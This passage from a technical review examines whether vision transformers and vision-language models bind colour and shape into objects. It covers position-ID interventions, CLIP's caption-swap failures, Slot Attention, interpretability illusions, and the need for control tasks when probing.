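For each head, they calculated how far the copying shifted the model's scores towards the predicted answer. If the model first scored "blue" 4 points above "red" and afterwards scored "red" 1 point above "blue", the shift would be 5 points. The heads that passed on location, called position ID heads, were mostly in layers 18 to 21. The feature retrieval heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27, as one would expect if they used the location that the earlier heads supplied. These later heads attended mainly to the image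 patches of the object that the model was about to describe.

In the most direct test, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position IDs of two objects. They showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one, identified by its shape. To swap the IDs, they estimated the average difference between the patches' keys at two places, added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. They did not change the values, from which an attention head collects the colour. If the model finds an object's colour by matching its location to the keys, it should now report the other object's colour.

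The change worked 93% to 99% of the time when made in layers 21 to 28, depending on the two locations. It worked far less well when made in earlier layers or in all layers at once. This is good evidence that the model uses location to assign colours to shapes, although it comes from a single model.

The position IDs also help explain some of the model's errors. When objects shared colours and shapes, the model's record of their locations weakened and its descriptions became less accurate. Assouel and colleagues replaced the layer 18 activation at the final word with an average from images that had more distinct objects and the missing object in the same place.

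| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Same, with the activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 by 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, choosing the right average required knowing where the missing object was, so the replacement effectively gave the model the location it was supposed to work out. The experiment shows that poor location information causes part of the error, but not why the information is poor.

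The use of location also does not imply that the model had grouped patches into objects. Every shape occupied its own block of patches at a fixed place on the grid, so an index for that place would work just as well even if the model did not represent where one object ended and the next began. Overlapping objects would be a harder test.

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that training on images makes models rely less on position. By position they mean order in a text, whereas a position ID marks a place in an image, so their finding need not contradict the earlier ones. They trained a small transformer on texts that first listed coloured shapes and then gave each shape an item number. The question named a colour, and the model had to find the shape of that colour and then its item number. The model was always right with up to eight shapes, as in training,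 but its accuracy averaged 37.2% with more.

They then trained the same model on images of the shapes, followed by a mixture of images and text. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%, although it had still never seen more than eight shapes at once. Image tokens take up many positions, so the model might have benefited from experience with longer inputs. To check this, they inserted meaningless tokens into the text-only model's training texts. That raised its accuracy to 57.5%, which accounts for only part of the gain.

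They used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method and found that the text-only model relied almost entirely on order in its last layer, while the image-trained model mostly matched content. They call matching by content symbolic binding, which is the same as the lexical mechanism above. They suggest that training on images encourages it because a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its position doesn't help identify the answer.

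Probes also showed that in the text-only model, the token for a shape carried little information about the shape's colour. One part of the model found the position of the queried colour, another found the position of each shape, and the model answered by matching the positions. It could answer questions about a green circle without ever combining "green" and "circle" in one activation. In the image-trained model, the colour information moved into the shape's token. Judged by behaviour, both models bind colour to shape, but only the image-trained model has anything like a representation of the whole object.

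Large models changed in the same direction. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions on a text task, and calculated the ratio of symbolic to positional binding at the layer that mattered most. With visual training, the ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. The ratio was already above 1 in all three language models, and only the Qwen 3 increase is large. These results concern how the language model pairs things in a text, so they do not show that the vision transformer supplying the image tokens had bound anything.

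### Scrambling the same-object signal

The best-known interventions on standalone vision transformers are by Li and colleagues, who scrambled the IsSameObject signal in DINOv2-Large. At layer 18, where their probe was most accurate, they used the probe's learned matrix to isolate the supposed binding part of each patch's activation. They then shuffled these parts at random among the patches of an image, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged.

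They measured the effect with two kinds of segmentation. Semantic segmentation labels each patch with a class, such as "car", while instance segmentation also separates one car from another. The score for both is mIoU, the average Jaccard index of the predicted and true regions. They also measured the DINO loss, the error on DINOv2's training task.

| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
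| Semantic segmentation (mIoU, %) | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 |
| Instance segmentation (mIoU, %) | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

The loss rose by about 9%. The instance segmentation score fell by about a fifth, and the semantic segmentation score by about a ninth. We would expect instance segmentation to suffer more if the scrambled part mainly distinguished individual objects.

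In a second experiment, they tried to improve the signal. They used the true outlines of the objects to replace the binding part of each patch with the average for its object. Instance segmentation rose to 37.02. Semantic segmentation fell slightly to 43.59, although an equal mixture of the average and the original raised it to 44.91.

Li and colleagues are right not to claim a causal link to performance on other tasks. They retrained the segmentation heads, the small classifiers that turn activations into labels, on the altered activations. A retrained head shows how much useful information a new classifier can still find, which is much the same thing a probe measures. It doesn't show what DINOv2 does with that information, since only the DINO loss comes from the trained network itself.

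The loss has a different weakness, because almost any damage to layer 18 should increase it. The experiment needs a control that scrambles an equally large part of the activation unrelated to binding, and Li and colleagues do not report one. Random directions would not be enough, for the same reason that random vectors are a weak control in language models. The control directions should also vary as much from patch to patch as the binding part does, so that shuffling them disturbs the activations equally. The result would be more convincing if shuffling these directions raised the loss much less than shuffling the binding part.

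Another useful control would be to shuffle the binding parts only among patches of the same object. If these parts recorded only which object a patch belongs to, the shuffle should do almost no harm. If it did as much harm as shuffling them across the whole image, the parts would have to contain something else, such as each patch's exact position or texture.

The improvement from the true averages is also hard to interpret, because averaging any property within an object's true outline, even colour, makes the object's patches more alike and shows a classifier where the object ends. Given how much help this is, a gain of less than two points in instance segmentation is quite small.

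Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) came closer to a swap in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers to judge whether two objects were the same or different. The networks often developed two stages, with earlier layers representing each object's shape and colour and later layers comparing the objects. To test the first stage, the researchers looked for one subspace of an object's tokens that held its shape and another that held its colour. They then replaced the contents of one subspace with those from an object in another image. If the new shape or colour made the two objects match, the network should change its answer from "different" to "same", and in many cases it did.

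In this test, as in the exchange of binding IDs, researchers predict a specific change in the output. But a network can judge whether two objects are the same without binding, by checking whether the image contains only one colour and one shape. In the study's second, more demanding task, the network must judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, which it can't do from a list of the features in the whole image. Because the researchers trained the networks on these tasks, the results show what vision transformers can learn to do, but not what DINOv2 or CLIP does without such training.

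### Interventions that mislead

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when an intervention changes only one direction, or a few, within an activation.

Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 when a square is red and −1 when it is blue, but later layers don't use it. Another entry is always 0, but if it became negative, later layers would make the network output "blue". The network uses neither entry to represent colour, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

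Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction between the two entries, (1, 1)/√2. The activation is (1, 0) for a red square and (−1, 0) for a blue one, so their components along the diagonal are 0.71 and −0.71. Giving the red square the blue square's component means subtracting (1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second entry is now negative, and the network outputs "blue". This edit works by switching on a pathway that the network otherwise never uses, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network represents colour along the diagonal. Testing on new images would not reveal the mistake, because the edit works on every red square.

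Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models. They proposed checking for the illusion by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeating the intervention. In the example, only the second entry remains. It is 0 for both squares, so copying it changes nothing and the illusion disappears.

In a reply to the paper, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. A direction that a network uses may well include a part that later layers ignore. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

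The danger depends on how researchers choose the direction. A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the output may include dormant entries, because they make the intervention work. Lepori and colleagues learned their subspaces in roughly this way, so the objection applies more strongly to their results. Li and colleagues used a probe to choose what to scramble. Their probe was less likely to include dormant entries, since an entry that never varies doesn't help to predict which patches belong together.

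Feng and Steinhardt's difference vectors are safer still. In the example, the average difference between blue and red squares is (−2, 0). Adding it to the red square's activation gives (−1, 0), so the dormant entry stays at 0 and the answer remains "red". An average difference contains only directions in which the activations differ, so if adding it changes the answer, the network was probably responding to something that varies in its normal operation. The same reasoning applies to the ID vectors of Li and Webb and to the position IDs of Assouel and colleagues.

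## The case that networks hold features but not whole objects

When shown an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often picks the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" over the correct one. It evidently registers both colours and both shapes, so sceptics conclude that it doesn't represent which colour goes with which shape. They combine tests like this with an older theoretical argument about what ordinary networks can represent.

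### Why ordinary networks might lack objects

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks generalise less well than people because they cannot flexibly combine information spread across the network. In their view, a network needs to do three things:

- **Segregation:** form objects from raw input, for example by separating an apple from the table under it.
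- **Representation:** keep each object's features together, and apart from those of other objects.
- **Composition:** use the objects as building blocks for inference, for example to work out that the apple is bigger than the pear.

The second requirement creates a dilemma. If all objects share one set of features, a red apple beside a green pear activates the same features as a green apple beside a red pear. Greff and colleagues, following von der Malsburg, call this problem the "superposition catastrophe". Using a separate unit for each combination would avoid it, but then the representations of "red apple" and "red pear" would share nothing. What the network learned about red apples wouldn't carry over to red pears, and it couldn't easily tell that the two fruits match in colour.

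Greff and colleagues therefore want networks to describe every object with the same set of features, and to have some way of keeping objects apart that does not depend on what they look like. They argue that ordinary networks lack this because training fixes their connections, so information takes largely the same route whatever the scene. They cite as symptoms game-playing networks that fail when the paddle in Breakout shifts slightly, and networks that struggle to learn to tell whether two shapes are the same.

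The argument applies less clearly to transformers. Attention weights depend on the input, so a transformer routes information differently for each image. The vision transformers that Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned also learned to compare shapes, often quite well.

### Slots as a model of object representation

The simplest solution that Greff and colleagues describe is to give each object its own slot, a vector reserved for one object at a time. The best-known version is Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It starts with a few slots, filled with random numbers, and a vector for each location in the image. It then repeats the following steps a few times:

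1. Compute a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each location.
2. Score every slot against every location with a dot product, as in ordinary attention.
3. For each location, convert its scores into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Update each slot using the weighted average of the values it has claimed.

Step 3 makes the slots compete. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 across the locations, so two tokens can both gather all their information from the same patch. In Slot Attention, the weights for each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. If a patch of the red square scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Slot A then takes in more of the red square and may score 4 with the same patch in the next round, which raises its weight to 0.98 if slot B still scores 0.

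The random starting values also matter, because two slots that started equal would stay equal, for the same reason that the identical patches do in Li and colleagues' proof.

Locatello and colleagues trained one version to reconstruct images from the slots. Each slot produces a picture and a mask showing where that picture should appear, and the model uses the masks to combine the pictures into one image. If the training works, one slot holds "red" and "square" and another holds "blue" and "circle", both in the same format. A researcher can then remove or replace a whole object by editing one vector. But the training doesn't guarantee this division, and a slot may hold half an object, or an object together with its shadow.

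Greff and colleagues also describe spatial slots, each tied to a place in the image. The patch tokens of a vision transformer fit this description fairly well. They share a format, because the same weights process every patch, but a large object spans many tokens and no single one represents the whole object. By this standard, a signal that two patches belong to the same object could help the network group an object's patches, but the network would still need to use the group as a unit.

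### Captions with the pairs swapped

CLIP has been the main subject of behavioural tests, because its training makes them easy to run. One encoder converts an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how well the caption matches the image. Researchers can compare several captions with the same image and see which one scores highest.

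In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on synthetic images of single objects, pairs of objects and objects in spatial relations. CLIP could combine an adjective and a noun when there was only one object, but its performance fell sharply when the task depended on which concepts belonged together.

The choice of wrong answers determines what such a test can show. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) describes the CLEVR-Binding dataset, in which an image might contain a red sphere and a blue cube. The candidates are "red sphere", the swapped pairs "red cube" and "blue sphere", and two other wrong pairs. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A network with a perfect list of the features could often exclude the last two candidates but would have to guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. A score near 33% therefore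 suggests that the network represents the features well but does not bind them into objects, while a score near 20% would suggest that it does not represent even the features.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on photographs in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A "bag of words" is a text's words without their order. One part of their ARO benchmark has 28,748 cases in which a model chooses between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Random guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 62%, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%.

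CLIP's score became the sceptics' standard evidence, but BLIP and X-VLM scored high on the same test, so not all vision-language models failed, even in 2022. Their scores may be somewhat too high, because "open cat" is an odd phrase and a model could sometimes reject the wrong caption without using the image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explain why a model like CLIP might never learn to bind. Its training task is to pick the right caption for an image from a large batch. If the other captions describe a beach and a kitchen, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right one, without any information about which is eating the other. To check this, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and asked several models to match images with captions again. Most lost little accuracy. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them also had little effect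 on accuracy. A model can therefore do well at its training task without binding, although this doesn't prove that it ignores binding information when it is available.

### Scenes whose objects share features

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) adapted Treisman and Gelade's search task to test models that answer in words, including GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models found a green circle among red circles every time, with up to 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with 5 objects, but accuracy dropped substantially as objects were added.

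They then asked the models to list every object in a scene, and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The number of errors rose with the number of triplets and with the number of objects.

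This is good evidence that similar objects cause errors, but less direct evidence of mispairing. Campbell and colleagues measured errors by the number of edits needed to correct the model's list. A model that leaves out the green triangle because it has already listed something green also makes an error, but it hasn't mispaired any features. Comparing how often models reported a yellow X with how often they reported some other combination absent from the scene would have isolated the mistakes the theory predicts.

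Their counting experiment also involves telling instances apart, which is a different ability from assigning features to objects. Models counted most accurately when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurately when all the objects were identical. If every object is a red square, no feature can be assigned to the wrong object, so misassigned features can't explain the errors in that case.

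In *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on Raven's matrices, puzzles with a three-by-three grid of patterns and one cell missing. The model sometimes merged elements of neighbouring cells, producing what they call "Chimera descriptions". It described one cell with a triangle as having a triangle with an X inside, apparently taking the X from the cell next to it.

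Zhang and colleagues then supplied each cell as a separate image along with the full puzzle. On 60 generated puzzles, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 21.2%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Campbell and colleagues found a similar benefit when they split a visual analogy problem into three images. GPT-4V's accuracy at reporting all the features rose from 85% to 100%, and its accuracy on the analogy rose from 91% to 99%.

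Both teams attribute the gains to reduced confusion between objects. That is plausible, but showing each pattern in a separate image may also give the model more tokens per pattern, and so finer detail. A control could enlarge the whole puzzle until each cell gets as many tokens as it would in its own image. Confusion between cells can't be the only difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' test, since people solve about 85% of such puzzles and the model remained far below that with the cells separated.

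The pattern of errors also weakens the sceptics' case. In the search for a green L, every image contains red, green, L and T. A model with only a list of features could not tell images with the target from images without it, so it would be right half the time, however few objects there were. The models were 90% accurate with 5 objects, so they bound features in small scenes, though less reliably in crowded ones.

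Campbell and colleagues also conclude that binding errors are evidence of shared features. If a model had a separate unit for each combination of color and shape, a red L and a green T could not combine to look like a green L. On this account, the models have the common format that Greff and colleagues want but lack a reliable way to keep objects apart.

### Later models on similar tests

The models in these experiments are now old, but the problem persisted in newer ones. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) gave the search task to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and examined the model's internal representations. It attributes the errors to interference in attention between objects whose representations partly overlap, an explanation Campbell and colleagues had proposed from behaviour alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small open model, so its errors are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

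*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how well models handle the elements of a scene separately and jointly. It treats a lower joint score as a sign that models have difficulty with binding. The table shows accuracy at one level of complexity.

| Model | Separately (%) | Jointly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 41.3 | 28.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
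| Qwen3 | 45.4 | 33.1 |
| CE-CLIP | 38.5 | 49.9 |

The exception is CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately confusing captions. It did better when features were tested together, so the weakness seems to depend at least partly on training, not only on CLIP's design.

Fine-tuning helps more with some tasks than others. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) introduced another version, MACCO-CLIP, which improved on an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP model by 26.9% on ARO's word-order tests but by only 2.3% on the attribute test. The smaller figure is the relevant one for binding, because the word-order tests contrast a normal caption with scrambled versions, and a model can improve on them by learning what a normal caption looks like.

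### Missing information or a failed readout

When CLIP chooses the wrong caption, the fault could lie in the image vector, the caption vector or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested these separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They concluded that both vectors encode which attributes belong to which objects, but that the comparison loses this information.

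For example, suppose the image encoder outputs (1, 0) for an orange square and a blue triangle, and (−1, 0) when the colors are swapped, while the caption encoder outputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the corresponding captions. A probe trained on either encoder's vectors could tell the two scenes apart perfectly. But the dot product of either image with either caption is 0, so CLIP could do no better than chance at matching them.

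Koishigarina and colleagues used synthetic scenes with two objects. For each kind of object, they trained two linear probes to predict its colour or other attribute, one from the image vectors and one from the caption vectors. One of their datasets, PUG:SPARE, corrects a flaw in an earlier set of animal scenes, in which a probe could have succeeded by using position because some attributes always appeared on the left and others on the right.

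| Test scenes | Probe on image vectors (%) | CLIP choosing between two captions (%) | The same, after a learned linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 50 | 94 |

The paper compares the probes' accuracy with a chance level of 12% for CLEVR and PUG:SPARE, which have eight possible answers. This is the wrong baseline for binding, because a network that represents the two colours in a scene, but not which object has which, could still get the cube's colour right about 50% of the time.

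The researchers also ran a better control, in which they trained new encoders only to register which attributes were present. The same kind of probe scored 66% on these encoders' image vectors, well below the 96% for CLIP. On caption vectors, it scored 85% for the control and 100% for CLIP. A list of colours alone could not support 85%, so the control's caption encoder must have retained some information about pairs that its training did not require.

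The image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects in the scene increased. That is still far higher than a probe could achieve from a list of the scene's colours alone, since a crowded scene contains most of the colours.

A classifier trained to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP itself stayed at chance when it had to choose by caption. In principle, exact counts could reveal the target without binding color to shape, because adding a red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one, but CLIP seems unlikely to count 35 objects so precisely.

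To repair the comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the caption vector by a learned matrix A. This changed the match between an image vector x and a caption vector y from xᵀy to xᵀAy. They trained A on correct captions and on captions with the pairs swapped. Using A raised accuracy on new scenes to between 94% and 97%. Multiplying the caption vector by A cannot add anything to the image vector, so the image vector must already have contained the pairs.

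However, the repaired score has the same form as a quadratic probe, so it shows that a trained comparison can read the pairs but not that CLIP uses them. The repair also helped much less on photographs. On ARO's attribute test, a map trained on COCO captions raised CLIP's score from 63% to 69%, and fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights raised it to only 71%. The image vectors may therefore lack some of the pairs for real scenes.

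Another limitation of the probes is that CLIP could have passed them with a separate code for "red cube", a solution that Greff and colleagues reject because it has no common format. A probe for the colour of cubes can learn the answer "red" only from red cubes. The paper describes the test scenes as new compositions, but presumably only the combination of two objects was new, not the red cube itself. Koishigarina and colleagues say that they tested binding, not generalisation to new combinations.

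Their results still refute the simple version of the sceptical argument. A wrong answer shows that the pairing was lost somewhere between image and answer, but not where. Reliably choosing the right caption over a swapped one is more informative. If the wording alone doesn't reveal which caption is right, the pairing must have been available at every stage between image and answer.

Where information is lost also depends on which part of the network researchers probe. Huang and colleagues found that the CLS token contained less than half of the binding information in their scenes, while the patch tokens together contained nearly all of it. In *How structured are the representations in transformer-based vision encoders?* (2024), Khajuria and colleagues reported a related division in photographs from COCO. The CLS token mostly carried the few objects that mattered for the network's training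 task, while tokens from the other objects still represented those objects well. They also found that information about the scene was spread widely across tokens, and they consider it too entangled for tokens to serve as symbol-like objects.

Even when the patch tokens contain the right information, a language model that receives them still has to locate it. In the model Assouel and colleagues studied, part of the error came from poor position IDs.

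Greff and colleagues could accept all of this and keep their main claim, because they require objects that the network can use as building blocks. Pairs that only an added probe or matrix can read don't meet that requirement. The disagreement is then about what to call a representation. CLIP represents the orange square if readable information is enough, but if the network must use that information, CLIP's failure with captions counts against this, at least for the one task it was trained to perform.

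### Separating objects in advance

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein and colleagues question whether slots are still necessary. Segmentation models can now cut the objects out of an image, and an ordinary network can then encode each one separately. This gives one vector per object, as slots were meant to, and works well on standard tests of object discovery. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore think that separating objects is largely solved, and that researchers should study what it is useful for, such as recognising an object against a misleading background.

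This is a strong argument about engineering, but it doesn't resolve the sceptics' question about what happens inside a network. Encoding one object at a time removes the chance of confusing it with its neighbours, as splitting the Raven puzzles did. A network that produces a good vector for a red square on its own may still fail to represent which shape is red when the image also contains a blue circle.

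## Does the probe find the structure or learn it itself?

Li and colleagues chose simple probes so that a high score would reflect what the network represents rather than what the probe learned. But a probe with a simple formula can still have the capacity to learn a lot, perhaps enough to identify the objects itself.

### The capacity of a quadratic probe

DINOv2-Large represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. The table shows how many weights each kind of probe therefore needs, not counting the single added constant.

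| Probe | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1,024 |
| Diagonal quadratic | 1,024 |
| Quadratic, limited to 10 directions | 10,240 |
| Full quadratic, counting each symmetric pair of weights once | 524,800 |
| Full quadratic, before imposing symmetry | 1,048,576 |

Li and colleagues describe two ways of training the quadratic probe. The first trains a full 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to favor a matrix that uses few directions. The second fixes the number of directions in advance.

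The full version can memorise a lot. If 1,024 patches have activations such that none is a weighted sum of the others, those activations form the columns of an invertible square matrix X. Before the constant is added and σ is applied, the probe's scores for all pairs form the table XᵀWX. Setting W = (Xᵀ)⁻¹SX⁻¹ makes this table equal any chosen symmetric table S. The probe can therefore fit any labels, even random ones, for the 523,776 pairs among these patches, which amount to only 16 images at the 64 patches per image used in Li and colleagues' training. A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels for at most 1,025 pairs.

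Training the probe on more images and with weight decay makes memorising harder, and testing it on new images shows whether it has memorised. But this test doesn't detect a probe that has itself learned a general rule, such as "patches with similar fur belong together", because the rule also works on new images.

### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models met this problem first. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe a second time, on labels the network cannot have learned. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this only by memorising words one at a time. They defined selectivity as

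selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They also tested probes that take two activations and predict which other word a given word depends on, as "red" depends on "square". The control version again assigns each word a rule at random, so that the word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

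| Task | Probe | Real (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Word pairs | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Word pairs | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Word pairs | Small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe multiplies entries of two activations, as the quadratic same-object probe does, and it learned most of an arbitrary task. A quadratic formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe mostly reads structure already in the activations. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, made the bilinear probe much more selective. Weight decay helped less, with a selectivity of 7.9.

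Selectivity also depends on the network. A layer that preserves each word's identity makes the control task easier, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) pointed out after its own probe scored a surprisingly high 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer as much as the probe.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) later applied the method to the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. Its probes scored between 10% and 16% on a control version of the task of naming objects in photographs.

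### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, she can use that relation to shorten the message.

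In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block.

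For example, take 1,000 patch pairs labelled "same" or "different". The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on them gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for every remaining pair, each of those labels needs 0.15 bits, and the total is 237 bits. With another network, the probe might stay at 0.5 for the next 400 pairs and reach 0.9 only for the last 500, for a total of 576 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the relation is much easier to learn from the first network.

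A "variational" version instead includes the probe's weights in the description length, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. The two versions gave similar results. On ELMo's initial word vectors, accuracy was higher for random parts of speech (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

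### The information in the image

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between finding structure and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's average error in bits, H_q(T | R), can never be lower than H(T | R), so

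I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can, however large.

The same reasoning also makes the result less interesting. Processing can lose information but never add any, so activations cannot contain more about a scene's objects than the image does. If no two images produce the same activations, it should be possible in principle to recover the image from them, and nothing has been lost either. A perfect probe would then do equally well on DINOv2, MAE and even a network with random weights. (The argument ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer.)

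Probes do give different results for different networks, so they must be measuring something other than how much information a network contains. Pimentel and colleagues call it ease of extraction and say that the field still needs a rigorous definition. Their own results show why. They compared BERT, a language model that takes account of the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which represent each word on its own. In theory BERT cannot contain less information about parts of speech than fastText, yet the estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages because the probes had limited data.

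The statement that DINOv2 "contains" same-object information is therefore almost uninformative. A more substantial claim is that a particular simple operation can extract it. Attention gives a good reason to choose a quadratic operation, and it also suggests a limit on the probe's size. Each attention head in DINOv2-Large uses queries and keys with 64 entries, so a probe with many more than 64 directions could extract information that no single head could. Measuring the probe's accuracy at several sizes, including 64 directions, would show whether this matters. Li and colleagues' evidence that the signal lies in a small subspace suggests that a probe of limited size would do well.

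### MAE as a natural control

A probe's accuracy means little by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the comparisons researchers use to interpret it, including simple baselines, networks with random weights, and upper bounds such as human performance.

The comparison with MAE is the best control of this kind in Li and colleagues' work. MAE has the same general design and number of entries per patch as DINOv2-Large, so its score of only 76.3% makes it unlikely that the probe learned to find objects entirely by itself.

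However, the probe may still be learning part of the structure itself when applied to DINOv2. Suppose both DINOv2 and MAE encode properties such as "brown fur" and "dog", but MAE encodes them in a more tangled form that is harder to read. A quadratic probe could then learn to match patches that share these properties in DINOv2 but not in MAE. It would succeed only on DINOv2, even if neither network represented which patches belong together.

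The training settings may also favour one network. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, compares each trained network with a randomly initialised copy. When it then trained both networks in full, a shared learning rate left the random copy undertrained and exaggerated the benefit of the original training. Li and colleagues report one learning rate for all their probes, and MAE's activations may have needed a different one.

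The networks also processed the images somewhat differently. DINOv2 received each image whole. For CLIP, Li and colleagues enlarged the image and cut it into regions of 224 by 224 pixels, and they seem to have done something similar for MAE and the supervised network. Patches in different regions could not exchange information, which would make grouping harder. But this cannot be the main reason for MAE's low score, since CLIP and the supervised network reached 83% and 84%.

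### Controls still missing

Li and colleagues compare their probe with simpler rules based on distance, similarity and attention. Neither they nor Singal reports results for an untrained network, raw pixels or random object labels.

**An untrained network** has the same design as the trained one but random weights. Its outputs still carry information about colour and position, so a probe's score on them shows how well the probe can do without anything the network learned. The effect of training varies by task. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones but kept its word vectors, accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.3% for parts of speech, but from 89.7% to 79.9% for word pairs. If an untrained vision transformer reached 80% on the same-object task, training would not be needed to explain 7.4 of DINOv2's 17.6 points above the baseline. Caron and colleagues included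 an untrained network when they measured attention maps, so the control is practical.

Training the probe on **raw pixels and positions** would show how much it can get from the patches themselves. Each patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 colour values, to which a researcher could add its coordinates. A fair test should also include the sum of the squared coordinates and a constant 1, because a quadratic probe needs them to calculate the distance between two patches. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a similar control for video models. A probe given only brightness, contrast and motion reached an AUC between 0.58 and 0.66, so a model's score of 0.65 would have been little evidence that the model had learned anything more.

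Hewitt and Liang's random-label control has to be adapted for objects, because it relies on the same words appearing in training and testing, whereas a new photograph contains new objects. If a researcher labelled pairs by coin toss, no probe could beat the baseline on new images, so the test would reveal mistakes in the experiment but not what the probe can learn.

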